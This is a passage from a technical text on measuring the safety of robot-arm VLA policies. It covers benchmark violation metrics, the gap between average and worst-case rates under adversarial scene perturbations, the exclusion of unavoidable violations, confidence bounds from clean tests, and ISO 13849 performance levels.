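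One possible reason is that these prompts look nothing like the instructions in the training data. Peng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning policies on instructions that included the safety rule, then evaluating them with the same wording. When the task was to close a jar before lifting it, the rule helped all three policies. Among episodes in which $\pi_{0.5}$ touched a task object, the share that stayed safe rose from 61% to 74%. When the task was to move stacked dishes, that share fell from 70% to 62%. Familiar wording helps in some tasks but doesn't make the policy follow the rule reliably.

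### Collisions with obstacles and hands

LIBERO-Safety has one suite of tasks with obstacles on a table and another with a simulated hand holding an object in the air. Each suite has three difficulty levels with five tasks each. The obstacles are familiar and stationary at the easiest level, move along a line or circle at the next, and have unfamiliar shapes or hand postures at the hardest. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight policies on collision-free demonstrations from the two easier levels, then ran each task ten times with each of three random seeds.

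At the easiest obstacle level, the fully trained $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 58.0% of episodes and collided in 2.7%. A violation ends the episode as a failure, so no episode counts as both, and the remaining 39% failed for other reasons. Cui and colleagues describe arms that halted, swung back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. The 2.7% collision rate therefore doesn't mean that the policy got past the obstacle in the other 97.3% of episodes.

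Policies trained on more demonstrations seemed to collide less often. At the hardest level of the hand suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ collided in 12.7% of episodes after training on 50 demonstrations per task and in 10.0% after training on 500. With 150 episodes in each condition, that is 19 collisions against 15, a difference that could easily be chance. With the same increase in data, the collision rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned variant of the OpenVLA policy, fell further, from 20.0% to 11.7%, which makes a real effect more plausible.

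The content of the demonstrations appears to matter more than their number. Without training on these tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA-OFT collided in 76% and 80% of episodes. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, they still collided in 60% and 64%. A conventional motion planner given the exact position of everything had no collisions in the hand suite and succeeded in 87% of episodes, so most of these scenes leave room for a safe route.

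Cui and colleagues also randomly varied the easiest obstacle scenes. Rearranging the objects raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, but its success rate barely changed, from 58.0% to 56.3%, so measuring success alone would have missed the increase in collisions. Blurred images, a different camera angle, a new starting posture, a new background and unfamiliar objects all had smaller effects, with collision rates between 2.0% and 4.7%. If each condition again had 150 episodes, the new layouts added only five or six collisions, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

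### Violations per opportunity

The main measure in *SafeManip* is the number of violations per "triggered event", a moment when a rule starts to apply. For example, when the gripper grasps a bottle, the arm must hold it steadily until release. When the gripper lets go, the bottle must settle without rolling or falling.

Policies broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of episodes in the kitchen tasks and 3% to 27% in the LIBERO tabletop tasks. In the kitchens, collision and contact rules applied most often, between 8.3 and 18.8 times per episode depending on the policy, compared with 1.5 to 2.2 times for release rules. Collisions therefore dominate a simple count of violations, even though the risk per event was similar for the two kinds of rule.

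This rate measures how often unwanted contacts become violations, but not how often the arm avoids contact when it comes near something, which limits its use for keep-out zones. Under the contact rule, an event begins with an unwanted contact, so passing close to a vase without touching it doesn't count as an opportunity.

Every policy had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per event in failed episodes as in successful ones. Failed episodes also contained more events, because the policies retried, grasped again and bumped into things, but dividing by the number of events removes that effect. The remaining gap probably has several causes. A policy that misjudges where a cup is may both knock it and fail to pick it up. A violation can also cause the failure directly, as when the arm drops the object it was meant to deliver. Differences between tasks may also contribute, since violations per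 event rose from about 0.03 in single-skill tasks to 0.075 in the longest ones, where failure is presumably more common too.

Successful episodes still had between 0.7 and 4.1 violations per 100 events. In tasks that involved plating or serving food, successful episodes had more violations than the average episode (about 10 per 100 events, compared with 6), so some policies evidently reached the goal through unsafe contact.

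A more capable policy isn't necessarily safer by this measure. On the tabletop tasks, policies with higher success rates had fewer violations per event, with a correlation of −0.99. On the kitchen tasks, the correlation was +0.66, but with only five policies that could be chance. Three differently trained versions of GR00T N1.5 give a more informative comparison because they shared an architecture and ran the same kitchen tasks. Their success rates ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055.

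### Inactivity mistaken for safety

GR00T N1.7 had the lowest rate of final-state violations in SafeStage, 39.3% compared with an average of 52.1% for the four policies. It also had the lowest overall success rate, 10.6%, and completed the task safely in 2.2% of episodes. Luo and colleagues suggest that its violation rate may be low partly because it rarely got as far as putting an object in its final place.

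The combined results for all four policies support this explanation. On the final-state tasks, 84% of successful episodes contained a violation but only 35% of failed ones did, so a policy that fails more often can have a lower violation rate. On the tasks about movement, failed episodes contained violations more often than successful ones, because an arm can hit something before it fails the task. GR00T N1.7 had a violation rate of 68.9% on those tasks, about the same as the other policies.

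Peng and colleagues built ManiGuard to separate careful policies from inactive ones. An episode counts as "engaged" once any part of the arm touches an object relevant to the task, and the scorer ignores a violation that was already present before then. Each episode is a safe success, an unsafe success, a safe failure or an unsafe failure. Safe failures include episodes in which the arm never touched a task object, which Peng and colleagues call "vacuous-safe". Since only engaged episodes can contain a counted violation,

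$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \Pr(\text{engaged}) \times \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged})$$

The table applies this to three policies before and after fine-tuning on ManiGuard's safe demonstrations. Each row covers 600 episodes in the unmodified scenes.

| Policy | Engaged | Violations, all episodes | Violations, engaged episodes | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, as released | 41.3% | 22.3% | 54.0% | 0.3% |
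| $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 17.5% | 20.9% | 29.8% |
| $\pi_0$, as released | 56.3% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 0.2% |
| $\pi_0$, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 23.8% | 24.9% | 27.0% |
| SmolVLA, as released | 33.0% | 16.8% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 37.3% | 42.1% | 7.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the policies avoided violations in 78% to 83% of episodes but completed almost no tasks. In half to four fifths of those violation-free episodes, the arm never touched a task object. Fine-tuning made all three policies less likely to break a rule once the arm engaged with task objects, but $\pi_0$ and SmolVLA engaged so much more often that their overall violation rates rose. The overall rate still matters because more violations mean more damage, such as dropped dishes, but it can't distinguish safer handling from inactivity.

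Policies with nearly equal success rates can differ in safety. The fine-tuned $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 32.0% and 31.8% of tasks, but $\pi_0$ broke a rule in 23.8% of episodes and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 17.5%. Across the four fine-tuned policies, which include GR00T N1.6, between 6% and 21% of successes were unsafe.

Engagement is an easy criterion to meet, and the violation rate also depends on the choice of tasks. More than a quarter of ManiGuard's episodes involve retrieving an item from cluttered tableware, and no policy broke a rule in those tasks. Leaving them out raises the fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$'s violation rate among engaged episodes from 20.9% to 29.4%.

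The number of events a policy triggers is a poor measure of its progress. In the *SafeManip* results, policies that triggered more events per episode succeeded less often, because much of that activity was fumbling. *SafeManip* therefore also reports "coverage", the share of the rules triggered in human demonstrations that the policy's episode also triggers. Coverage rose with success. When coverage is low, a policy may have broken few rules because it stalled before most of them applied.

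### Which figures can be compared

All four benchmarks include a version of $\pi_{0.5}$, but its violation rates are hard to interpret without the test conditions. It broke the safety condition in 71.8% of episodes on SafeStage's movement tasks, broke a rule in 17.5% of ManiGuard episodes after fine-tuning, and collided in 2.7% of episodes at LIBERO-Safety's easiest obstacle level. In SafeStage, the policy had no training on the tasks and faced hazards placed in its way. In LIBERO-Safety, it had trained on collision-free demonstrations of similar scenes, and near misses didn't count.

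The denominators also differ. The 71% from SafeStage is a share of successes, so the closest ManiGuard figure is the 6% to 21% of successes that were unsafe, not the violation rates in the table above. Neither figure is comparable to a rate per triggered event. LIBERO-Safety has no unsafe successes because its episodes stop at the first violation.

Violation rates aren't comparable when the rules differ, even if the tasks are the same. *SafeManip* and SafeVLA-Bench both draw on RoboCasa-365 kitchens, but *SafeManip* reports violations in 29% to 42% of episodes and SafeVLA-Bench in 47% to 59%. An arm that brushes a protected bottle without moving it commits a violation in LIBERO-Safety but not in SafeLIBERO, which counts a violation only if the object moves more than a centimeter.

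Comparisons are more reliable between policies tested on the same benchmark, in the same scenes and under the same rules, with success or engagement reported alongside the violation rate. Even then, violation rates in simulation may not predict those on real hardware. Peng and colleagues compared three fine-tuned policies in simulation and on a real Franka arm, across twelve matched combinations of policy, task and condition with 30 episodes each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for violations. One likely reason is that half of the comparisons used the cluttered-tableware tasks, which had produced no violations in the main simulated evaluation. The robot's operator also judged the real episodes by eye, whereas a program scored the simulated ones.

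## The average over a distribution and the worst case in a set

The 6.3% collision rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ in LIBERO-Safety's rearranged scenes is an average over many layouts. The same average could come from occasional collisions in all of them or from collisions on nearly every attempt in a few. To find out whether any permitted layout makes a collision certain, a tester has to measure the collision rate in the worst one.

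### Two violation rates

Let $\delta$ stand for one perturbation, meaning a complete list of the changes to an episode. Let $v(\delta)$ be the probability that an episode with those changes contains at least one violation. If the policy and the simulator always do the same thing in the same scene, $v(\delta)$ is either 0 or 1. If the policy samples its actions, $v(\delta)$ can lie in between. The average violation rate over a distribution $P$ and the worst-case rate over a perturbation set $D$ are

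$$R_P = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}\,[\,v(\delta)\,], \qquad R_D = \sup_{\delta \in D} v(\delta)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over perturbations drawn from $P$. The supremum, $\sup$, is the smallest number that $v$ never exceeds in $D$, in practice the highest violation rate in the set.

Computing the average requires $P$, which determines how much each perturbation counts, while computing the worst case requires only the limits of $D$. For example, "the vase stands within 10 centimeters of its usual place" defines a perturbation set, but a distribution must also specify whether the vase is usually near the middle of that range or near its edge.

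*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides testing similarly. Estimating the probability of failure requires a model of how likely each disturbance is, whereas falsification requires only one disturbance that makes the system fail. A third task, finding the most likely failure, uses both a search and a probability model.

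If every perturbation that $P$ can produce lies in $D$, the average can't exceed the worst case, but the worst case can be high even when the average is low.

### An example with four scene parameters

Suppose four things vary in the cup example: the position of the vase, the brightness of the lamp, the tilt of the camera and the weight of the cup. Each has a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values worse for the arm, and $P$ draws each value uniformly and independently. The cup enters the keep-out zone only if all four values lie in their worst tenth, above 0.9, and in that case it always does. Then

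$$R_P = 0.1^4 = 0.01\%, \qquad R_D = 100\%$$

If an arm has a 0.0001 probability of violating its keep-out zone in each random episode, a tester who runs 300 episodes has a chance of $1 - 0.9999^{300}$, or about 3%, of seeing at least one violation. The other 97% of the time, the tester sees none, even though one permitted arrangement of the scene makes the arm violate the zone every time.

The average depends heavily on $P$, including how the parameters vary together. Suppose the four values always rise and fall together because one person sets the table carelessly, leaving the vase too close, the lamp low, the camera crooked and the cup full. Each value is still in its worst tenth 10% of the time, but the average violation rate is 10%, a thousand times higher than if the values varied independently. A tester who measured only how each parameter varies on its own would not notice the difference.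 The worst case is 100% under both distributions.

The worst case is just as sensitive to the limits of $D$. If the tester limits the vase's position to at most 0.9 on its scale, $R_D$ falls from 100% to zero. Readers of a worst-case rate therefore need to know the limits and why the tester chose them.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure between the average and the worst case, developed for image classifiers. It ignores the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations and reports the highest loss among the rest. In the example, ignoring the worst 0.1% of scenes gives a violation rate of zero, and ignoring the worst 0.001% gives 100%. The measure still needs $P$, because a share of perturbations is defined only relative to a distribution.

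### Searching by clearance

Unlike random testing, a guided search uses near misses to choose the next scene, by giving each episode a score. For collisions, Corso and Moss's survey describes the usual score as the miss distance, the gap at the point of closest approach. For a keep-out zone, the natural score is the smallest clearance in the episode.

Suppose that as long as any of the four values $x_i$ is outside its worst tenth, the smallest clearance in millimeters is

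$$C = 50 \sum_{i=1}^{4} \max(0,\; 0.9 - x_i)$$

and that it drops below zero once all four are inside. With every value at 0.5, the clearance is 80 millimeters. The tester tries ten positions for the vase, one from each tenth of its range, and keeps the one with the smallest clearance, which is 60 millimeters. Doing the same for the lamp and the camera brings the clearance down to 40 and then 20 millimeters, and the right cup weight produces a violation. The whole search takes at most 40 episodes. Random testing would take 10,000 on average.

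Real searches have shown similar gains when failures are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested policies that keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median policy fell once in about 110,000 random episodes, but a guided search found a fall in 33. Including the 70 minutes spent training the program that guided it, the search was 61 times faster than random testing.

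A guided search has no advantage if the score stays flat until the violation occurs. If the score is only "violation" or "no violation", moving the vase from 0.5 to 0.95 doesn't change it, and the tester can't tell that the vase is now closer to a position that causes a violation. Clearance can be just as uninformative, because a learned policy might pass the vase at a steady 80 millimeters in every scene except the one combination that makes it mistake the vase for the tray.

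Uesato and colleagues had only a yes-or-no failure signal, so they trained a predictor on earlier versions of each policy, which failed more often. They then tested the finished policy in the situations to which the predictor gave the highest risk of failure. They acknowledge that this method does not work if the finished policy's failures are unlike the earlier ones.

The score can also lead the search to the wrong place. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) built six simulated workplaces, each with a deliberate safety flaw. A virtual worker chose one of 36 combined movements eight times in a row, which allows 2.8 trillion sequences. Random choices missed the flaw in 7 of 60 test runs, and a search guided by distance and estimated collision force missed it in one. In that run, the search settled on a collision too gentle to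 count as unsafe and missed the harder one.

A search gives only a lower bound on $R_D$. Even if it finds no violations, the true worst case could still be 100%. If the policy samples its actions, a single violating episode shows only that $v(\delta)$ is above zero. To estimate its value, the tester has to rerun the same perturbation with fresh random seeds. Finding one failure also doesn't show how many others exist. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure.

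### What a perturbation can change

The adversary in these tests is usually a search program, and $D$ defines what it may change. The limits in this table are invented for the cup example.

| What changes | Possible limit | How it can cause a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Each pixel changes by at most 2% | The policy misjudges where the vase is |
| Lighting | One lamp, from half to twice its usual brightness | A shadow or glare hides the vase's edge |
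| Object positions and shapes | Vase within 10 cm of its usual place, from a set of 20 vases | The usual route now passes through the zone |
| A moving obstacle | A hand that starts 1 m away and moves at up to 1.6 m/s | The zone moves toward the arm |
| Forces on the arm | A push of up to 10 newtons on any link | The arm leaves the path the policy chose |
| The instruction | Any rewording with the same meaning | The policy picks another object or route |

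Changing the camera image leaves the real vase and its zone in place, while moving the vase also moves the zone. Li and colleagues also let the attacker corrupt the arm's joint readings.

Limits on physical changes are easier to write down than limits on rewordings of an instruction. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of physical change with nine numbers: three angles for turning an object, four values for the position, spread and intensity of a light, and two coordinates for placing an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the table. Rewordings have no such scale, so somebody has to judge whether each one keeps the original meaning. If an adversary can write "knock over the vase", the test measures whether the policy follows instructions rather than whether it can avoid obstacles.

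Results for one row of the table may not hold for another. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested VLAs under 17 perturbations of actions, instructions, environments and observations. The policies were most fragile to perturbations of their actions, and those built to withstand visual changes were no more robust to the other kinds. A test that alters only the camera images could therefore miss the perturbations that affect the arm most.

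### What the adversary knows and when it acts

A white-box adversary can inspect the network's internal numbers and calculate which small change to an image would shift the action most. A black-box adversary can only run the policy and observe what happens, as Liu and colleagues' search does. Access to the network's internals affects how quickly the adversary finds a harmful perturbation but doesn't change $R_D$, which depends only on the policy and the set.

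The worst case may depend on whether the adversary can react during the episode. Suppose a policy passes the vase on the left or the right with equal probability, and the adversary controls an obstacle that can block one side. An adversary that must choose a side before the episode starts causes a violation half the time, while one that can wait to see which way the arm goes causes a violation every time. The obstacle has the same speed and size in both cases, so listing only the physical limits does not fully define $D$.

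If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, an adversary gains no advantage by reacting to the robot, because it can work out the best sequence of moves beforehand. Huck and colleagues assume that their simulated workplaces are deterministic, which is why they can search for a fixed sequence of human movements. That assumption may not hold for a VLA that samples its actions.

Altering what the policy sees is also different from acting in the same physical space. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) points out that other drivers can influence what a car's camera sees but can't add noise to arbitrary pixels. His team trained adversaries that could only move their own simulated bodies in games against another humanoid. In a penalty shootout, the adversary reliably beat most opponents while flailing on the ground, without touching them. The opponents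 did better when Gleave's team hid the adversary's position from them, so seeing its unusual posture was causing the failures.

### Violations that no controller could avoid

An adversary that may put an obstacle anywhere can put it on the arm. The clearance is then negative from the first step and $R_D$ is 100% for every policy, so the test can't distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Actual adversarial searches do produce impossible tests when they are allowed to. In the maze experiments in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), an adversary rewarded only for an agent's failure had an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) warn in *FREA* that driving scenarios can likewise end in unavoidable collisions if nothing limits how hostile the other vehicles can be.

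The usual reply is to restrict $D$ to cases in which some controller could have stayed safe. Write $c_t(\delta, \kappa)$ for the clearance at step $t$ when controller $\kappa$ runs the arm under perturbation $\delta$. The restricted set is

$$D_{\text{safe}} = \Big\{\, \delta \in D \;:\; \max_{\kappa}\, \min_{t}\; c_t(\delta, \kappa) \ge 0 \,\Big\}$$

A perturbation stays in the set only if the best controller for that perturbation has a smallest clearance of at least zero. This excludes an obstacle placed on the arm. Research on driving uses a similar idea called the largest feasible region, the set of situations from which a car driven as well as possible could still avoid a collision.

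Nobody can try every controller, so testers use substitutes. The most direct is to run a planner in each scene and keep only the scenes it solves. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a benchmark for robot-arm policies, does this, but its planner does not try to avoid collisions and may knock objects over on the way to the target. Its success shows that the task is possible, but not that it can be done safely. A planner that respected the keep-out zones would provide better evidence, since one safe run is enough to show that a perturbation belongs in $D_{\text{safe}}$. A failed run would show much less, because the planner might have missed a safe route.

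Dennis and colleagues use a second learning agent in place of a planner. The adversary's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's. An impossible maze gives no reward because both agents fail, so the adversary has to find mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't. For a robot arm, the adversary could receive a reward only when the tested policy violates the zone and a second policy does not under the same perturbation.

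A physical calculation is faster but depends on its assumptions. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates whether two vehicles could avoid each other by braking and steering at their physical limits, with no reaction time. It then looks for collisions that are avoidable by this standard but that the tested driving system fails to avoid. Suppose the edge of a keep-out zone suddenly appears 25 millimeters in front of the cup, which is moving at 250 millimeters a second. With the braking rate used earlier, 1.67 meters per second squared, the arm can stop in 19 millimeters if it reacts instantly. If it reacts one control step later, it needs 31 millimeters, so no controller with that delay can avoid the violation unless the arm can swerve.

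In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on 300,000 recorded traffic interactions to estimate whether a collision is still avoidable. They explain that watching the tested car alone isn't enough, because a better driving program may escape a situation that the car's own program can't. But their network is an approximation, so it can admit some cases where a collision is unavoidable and reject some where it is avoidable.

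The formula leaves two choices to the tester. One is what information the hypothetical controller receives. If the adversary turns off every light, a controller given the exact position of the vase can still avoid it, but a policy that relies on cameras may be unable to find it. For a fair comparison under changes to images or lighting, the controller should receive the same sensor readings as the policy.

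The tester must also decide whether the controller has to finish the task. If the vase is stationary and the arm starts outside the vase's zone, a controller that never moves is always safe. Every perturbation that meets these conditions therefore belongs in $D_{\text{safe}}$, even if the tray is inside the zone and the task can't be completed safely. This is reasonable if the policy is supposed to stop when it has no safe route. If the tester expects the policy to finish the task, the controller used to decide whether a perturbation belongs in $D_{\text{safe}}$ must finish it too.

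In some tests, whether a collision counts as a failure depends instead on what the system did. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, searched for pedestrian movements and sensor errors that would cause a simulated car to hit someone. The unrestricted search mostly found collisions that weren't the car's fault, and in some tests a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. When they counted only collisions in which the car had broken a set of rules for safe braking and steering, the search found more useful failures, including one in which sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all. Similarly, in Huck and colleagues' study, contact between the virtual worker and a stationary robot doesn't count as unsafe, because an unsafe state requires contact at a speed that could exceed the force limits.

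Testers should still report the excluded violations separately, because they can show that the arm moves too fast for its workplace.

### Malicious adversaries and natural conditions

Testers may search for the worst case even when nobody wants to harm the arm's users. If a malicious person could find the worst perturbation in $D$ and use it, for example by placing a printed pattern on the table to mislead the cameras, $R_D$ is the rate that matters, however rarely that perturbation would occur by chance. If nobody is choosing the conditions, the search is only a quick way to find rare violations, and the tester still has to estimate how often a careless table setter would produce the same scene.

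The limits of $D$ should reflect this purpose. An attacker could print a pattern designed to confuse the network, but Liu and colleagues use ordinary pictures and vary only their position. Their search can also turn objects to any angle, to represent accidents such as a cup tipping over. Tipped cups are realistic, but a failure with one doesn't by itself prove that another controller could have completed the task.

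Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, restrict the virtual worker to actions that fit the workflow and prioritize them by how far they depart from expected behavior. Cui, Liang and colleagues let the hostile vehicle choose only from the 20 next movements that are most likely under a model of normal traffic. Such restrictions make a discovered failure more believable, but they can exclude dangers that the model of normal behavior wrongly rates as implausible.

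A search can also help estimate the average. Uesato and colleagues test dangerous starting positions more often than $P$ would produce them, then give those results less weight to compensate. In the four-parameter example, a tester could draw each value from its worst tenth half the time instead of a tenth of the time. All four values would then fall in their worst tenths in one episode in 16, or about 19 times in 300 episodes. That is $5^4 = 625$ times as often as under $P$, so dividing the measured rate by 625 recovers the correct average of 0.01%. The tester has to know roughly where the dangerous region is, and can learn this from the search.

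### Training with perturbations and testing with them

Developers also use both kinds of perturbation to train policies, so a description of training can be mistaken for a test result. During training, the policy's parameters change in response to each perturbation, whereas in a test they stay fixed while the tester counts violations. For example, the phrase "trained with domain randomization" doesn't give the policy's violation rate under any distribution.

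Domain randomization trains a policy on simulated scenes with randomly drawn settings, in the hope that real scenes will fall within the range. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the background, lighting, camera position, table height and irrelevant objects during training, then measured the results separately in more than 10,000 trials on real robots. Varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying the background or lighting. Drawing new settings at every simulation step worked better than keeping them fixed for an episode.

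A training distribution can include unrealistic conditions, such as a kitchen background that changes many times a second, as long as the policy learns something useful from them. But a test distribution has to represent the conditions that the tester wants to make a claim about. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that an accurate model of the perturbations an image classifier will face is usually out of reach, so it matters more that training covers every perturbation of concern. Its classifiers generally did well when trained on larger variations than those in the test.

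Random training can still miss rare parameter combinations. In the four-parameter example, 10,000 random training episodes contain, on average, one from the dangerous region, so the policy has very little to learn from. Dennis and colleagues note that a policy can perform well on average across randomized settings and still perform poorly in a particularly difficult one.

Adversarial training focuses on the failures that a search has found. After Liu and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on such cases, its failure rate under the worst object rotations fell from 85.8% to 56.8%, while its failure rate in unmodified scenes rose only from 4% to 5%. These rates count task failures, so they don't measure how often the arm would have entered a keep-out zone.

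A policy that improves against one adversary may not improve against another. Gleave's team retrained a defeated policy against the adversary that had beaten it, and the policy learned to withstand that adversary. When they repeated the search against the retrained policy, they found a new adversary that won by tripping it. Replaying the training perturbations shows only whether the policy can handle those, so testers need to run a new search against the finished policy.

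## What tests with random perturbations can establish

A tester who draws scenes at random from a distribution $P$ and counts violations can put an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the share of episodes in which the policy violates the keep-out zone. This limit applies only to the policy, simulator, zone and distribution tested, so it doesn't cover a physical arm or the same policy after retraining. It also doesn't bound the worst case, because random draws may miss a rare scene in which the arm enters the zone every time.

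### The bound after a clean test

Suppose the policy's true per-episode rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The tester can rule out any $p$ at which a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest rate that remains satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

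Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

The 95% means that if the true violation rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no violations. This is different from a 95% chance that this policy's rate is below the bound, which would depend on how likely each rate seemed before the test.

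If a policy completes 50 episodes without entering the keep-out zone, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of entry is 5.8% of episodes. The TRI LBM Team ran 50 episodes per task, policy and condition on real hardware. A policy that enters the zone in one episode out of twenty would still complete 50 episodes without entering it about 8% of the time. After 300 episodes without an entry, the bound is 1.0%.

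Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues ran a larger test on a simulated lunar robot with four legs and an arm on its back. They ran 5,000 copies for one ten-second episode each and found no violation of any hard constraint, which gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the violation rate per episode. The hard constraints forbade falls, contact on any part other than the feet, and foot impacts above 150 newtons, so the result doesn't concern a keep-out zone. Episodes ran to their full length whether or not a violation occurred, so early stopping can't explain the lack of violations. But all 5,000 episodes used the easiest version of one terrain, and the bound applies only there.

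Most tests on real robots are far smaller. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition without confidence intervals. If no violations occur in 20 trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 10 trials, it could be as high as 26%.

### When the count is not zero

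The same reasoning works for any number of violations. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, state the exact version. After $k$ violations in $n$ episodes, the upper bound is the largest $p$ at which $k$ or fewer violations would still have at least a 5% chance:

$$p_{\max} = \max\Big\{\, p : \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} \ge 0.05 \Big\}$$

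With $k = 0$ the sum reduces to $(1-p)^n$. Three violations in 300 episodes give a measured rate of 1% and an upper bound of 2.6%.

Papers that report a range with a lower and an upper end often use the Wilson interval. It contains every rate $p$ for which the measured share $\hat{p} = k/n$ lies within $z = 1.96$ standard errors of $p$. Solving for $p$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

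For 3 violations in 300, the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives a lower end below zero for the same data. When a test finds no violations, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had shown violations to be impossible.

Confidence intervals are very wide when the sample is small. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports that one policy succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts to assemble a gear, with a Wilson interval from 5.3% to 29.7%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the intervals for ten trials, and the interval for zero successes extends to 28%. This limit is slightly higher than the 26% above because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end. For 50 clean episodes, switching from a one-sided to a two-sided interval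 raises the upper limit from 5.8% to 7.1%, so a safety claim should state which kind it uses.

### Choosing the number of episodes

To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, a tester needs at least 299 episodes if no violations are allowed. A policy with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail this test 26% of the time. If the tester runs 473 episodes and allows one violation, the confidence is the same, but that policy would fail only 8% of the time.

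The tester has to choose the number of episodes in advance. Suppose a policy's true violation rate is exactly 1%, and a developer keeps running batches of 299 episodes, hoping for one with no violations. Each batch has a 5% chance of being clean, so within ten batches the developer has a 40% chance of getting a result that seems to show a rate below 1%. Publishing only that batch would be misleading even if every episode in it was genuine.

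Some methods allow early stopping. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, describes a sequential test for comparing two policies that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier procedures. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, construct confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. Continuous scores can reduce the number of trials further. In one comparison that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites, establishing a difference took 80 trials with a pass-or-fail score and 18 with a continuous one.

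Measuring the smallest clearance in each episode could quickly show that one policy stays farther from the vase than another on average. But a policy with a good average can still violate the keep-out zone. For example, it could pass the vase at 20 centimeters in 99 episodes and hit it in the hundredth.

### Violations per hour and the performance levels of ISO 13849

Safety engineers usually count failures per hour of operation. If violations occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $H$ hours is $e^{-\lambda H}$. When no violations occur in $H$ hours of testing, the rule of three gives an upper bound on $\lambda$ of $3/H$ per hour.

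| Clean test | Bound per episode | Total running time | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 episodes of 20 s | 5.8% | 17 minutes | 10.8 |
| 300 episodes of 20 s | 1.0% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.8 |
| 5,000 episodes of 10 s | 0.06% | 13.9 hours | 0.22 |

The lunar result therefore doesn't rule out a fall or forbidden contact every 4.6 hours. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because a ten-second episode can't reveal a fault that takes a minute to develop.

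ISO 13849 is the standard for the parts of a machine's control system that carry out safety functions, such as stopping an arm when someone crosses a light curtain. It defines five performance levels, from a to e, each with a range of dangerous failures per hour. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* and Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* give the same figures. The last column applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range.

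| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

Level d is a useful reference point for robots. In SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), an engineer at the sensor maker explains that the previous edition of ISO 10218 often required level d regardless of the application, whereas the 2025 edition sets a level for each safety function according to its risk. Level d means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three million failure-free hours, which is about 340 years, or more than a billion ten-second episodes. The bound from the lunar study is about 200,000 times too high to establish level d.

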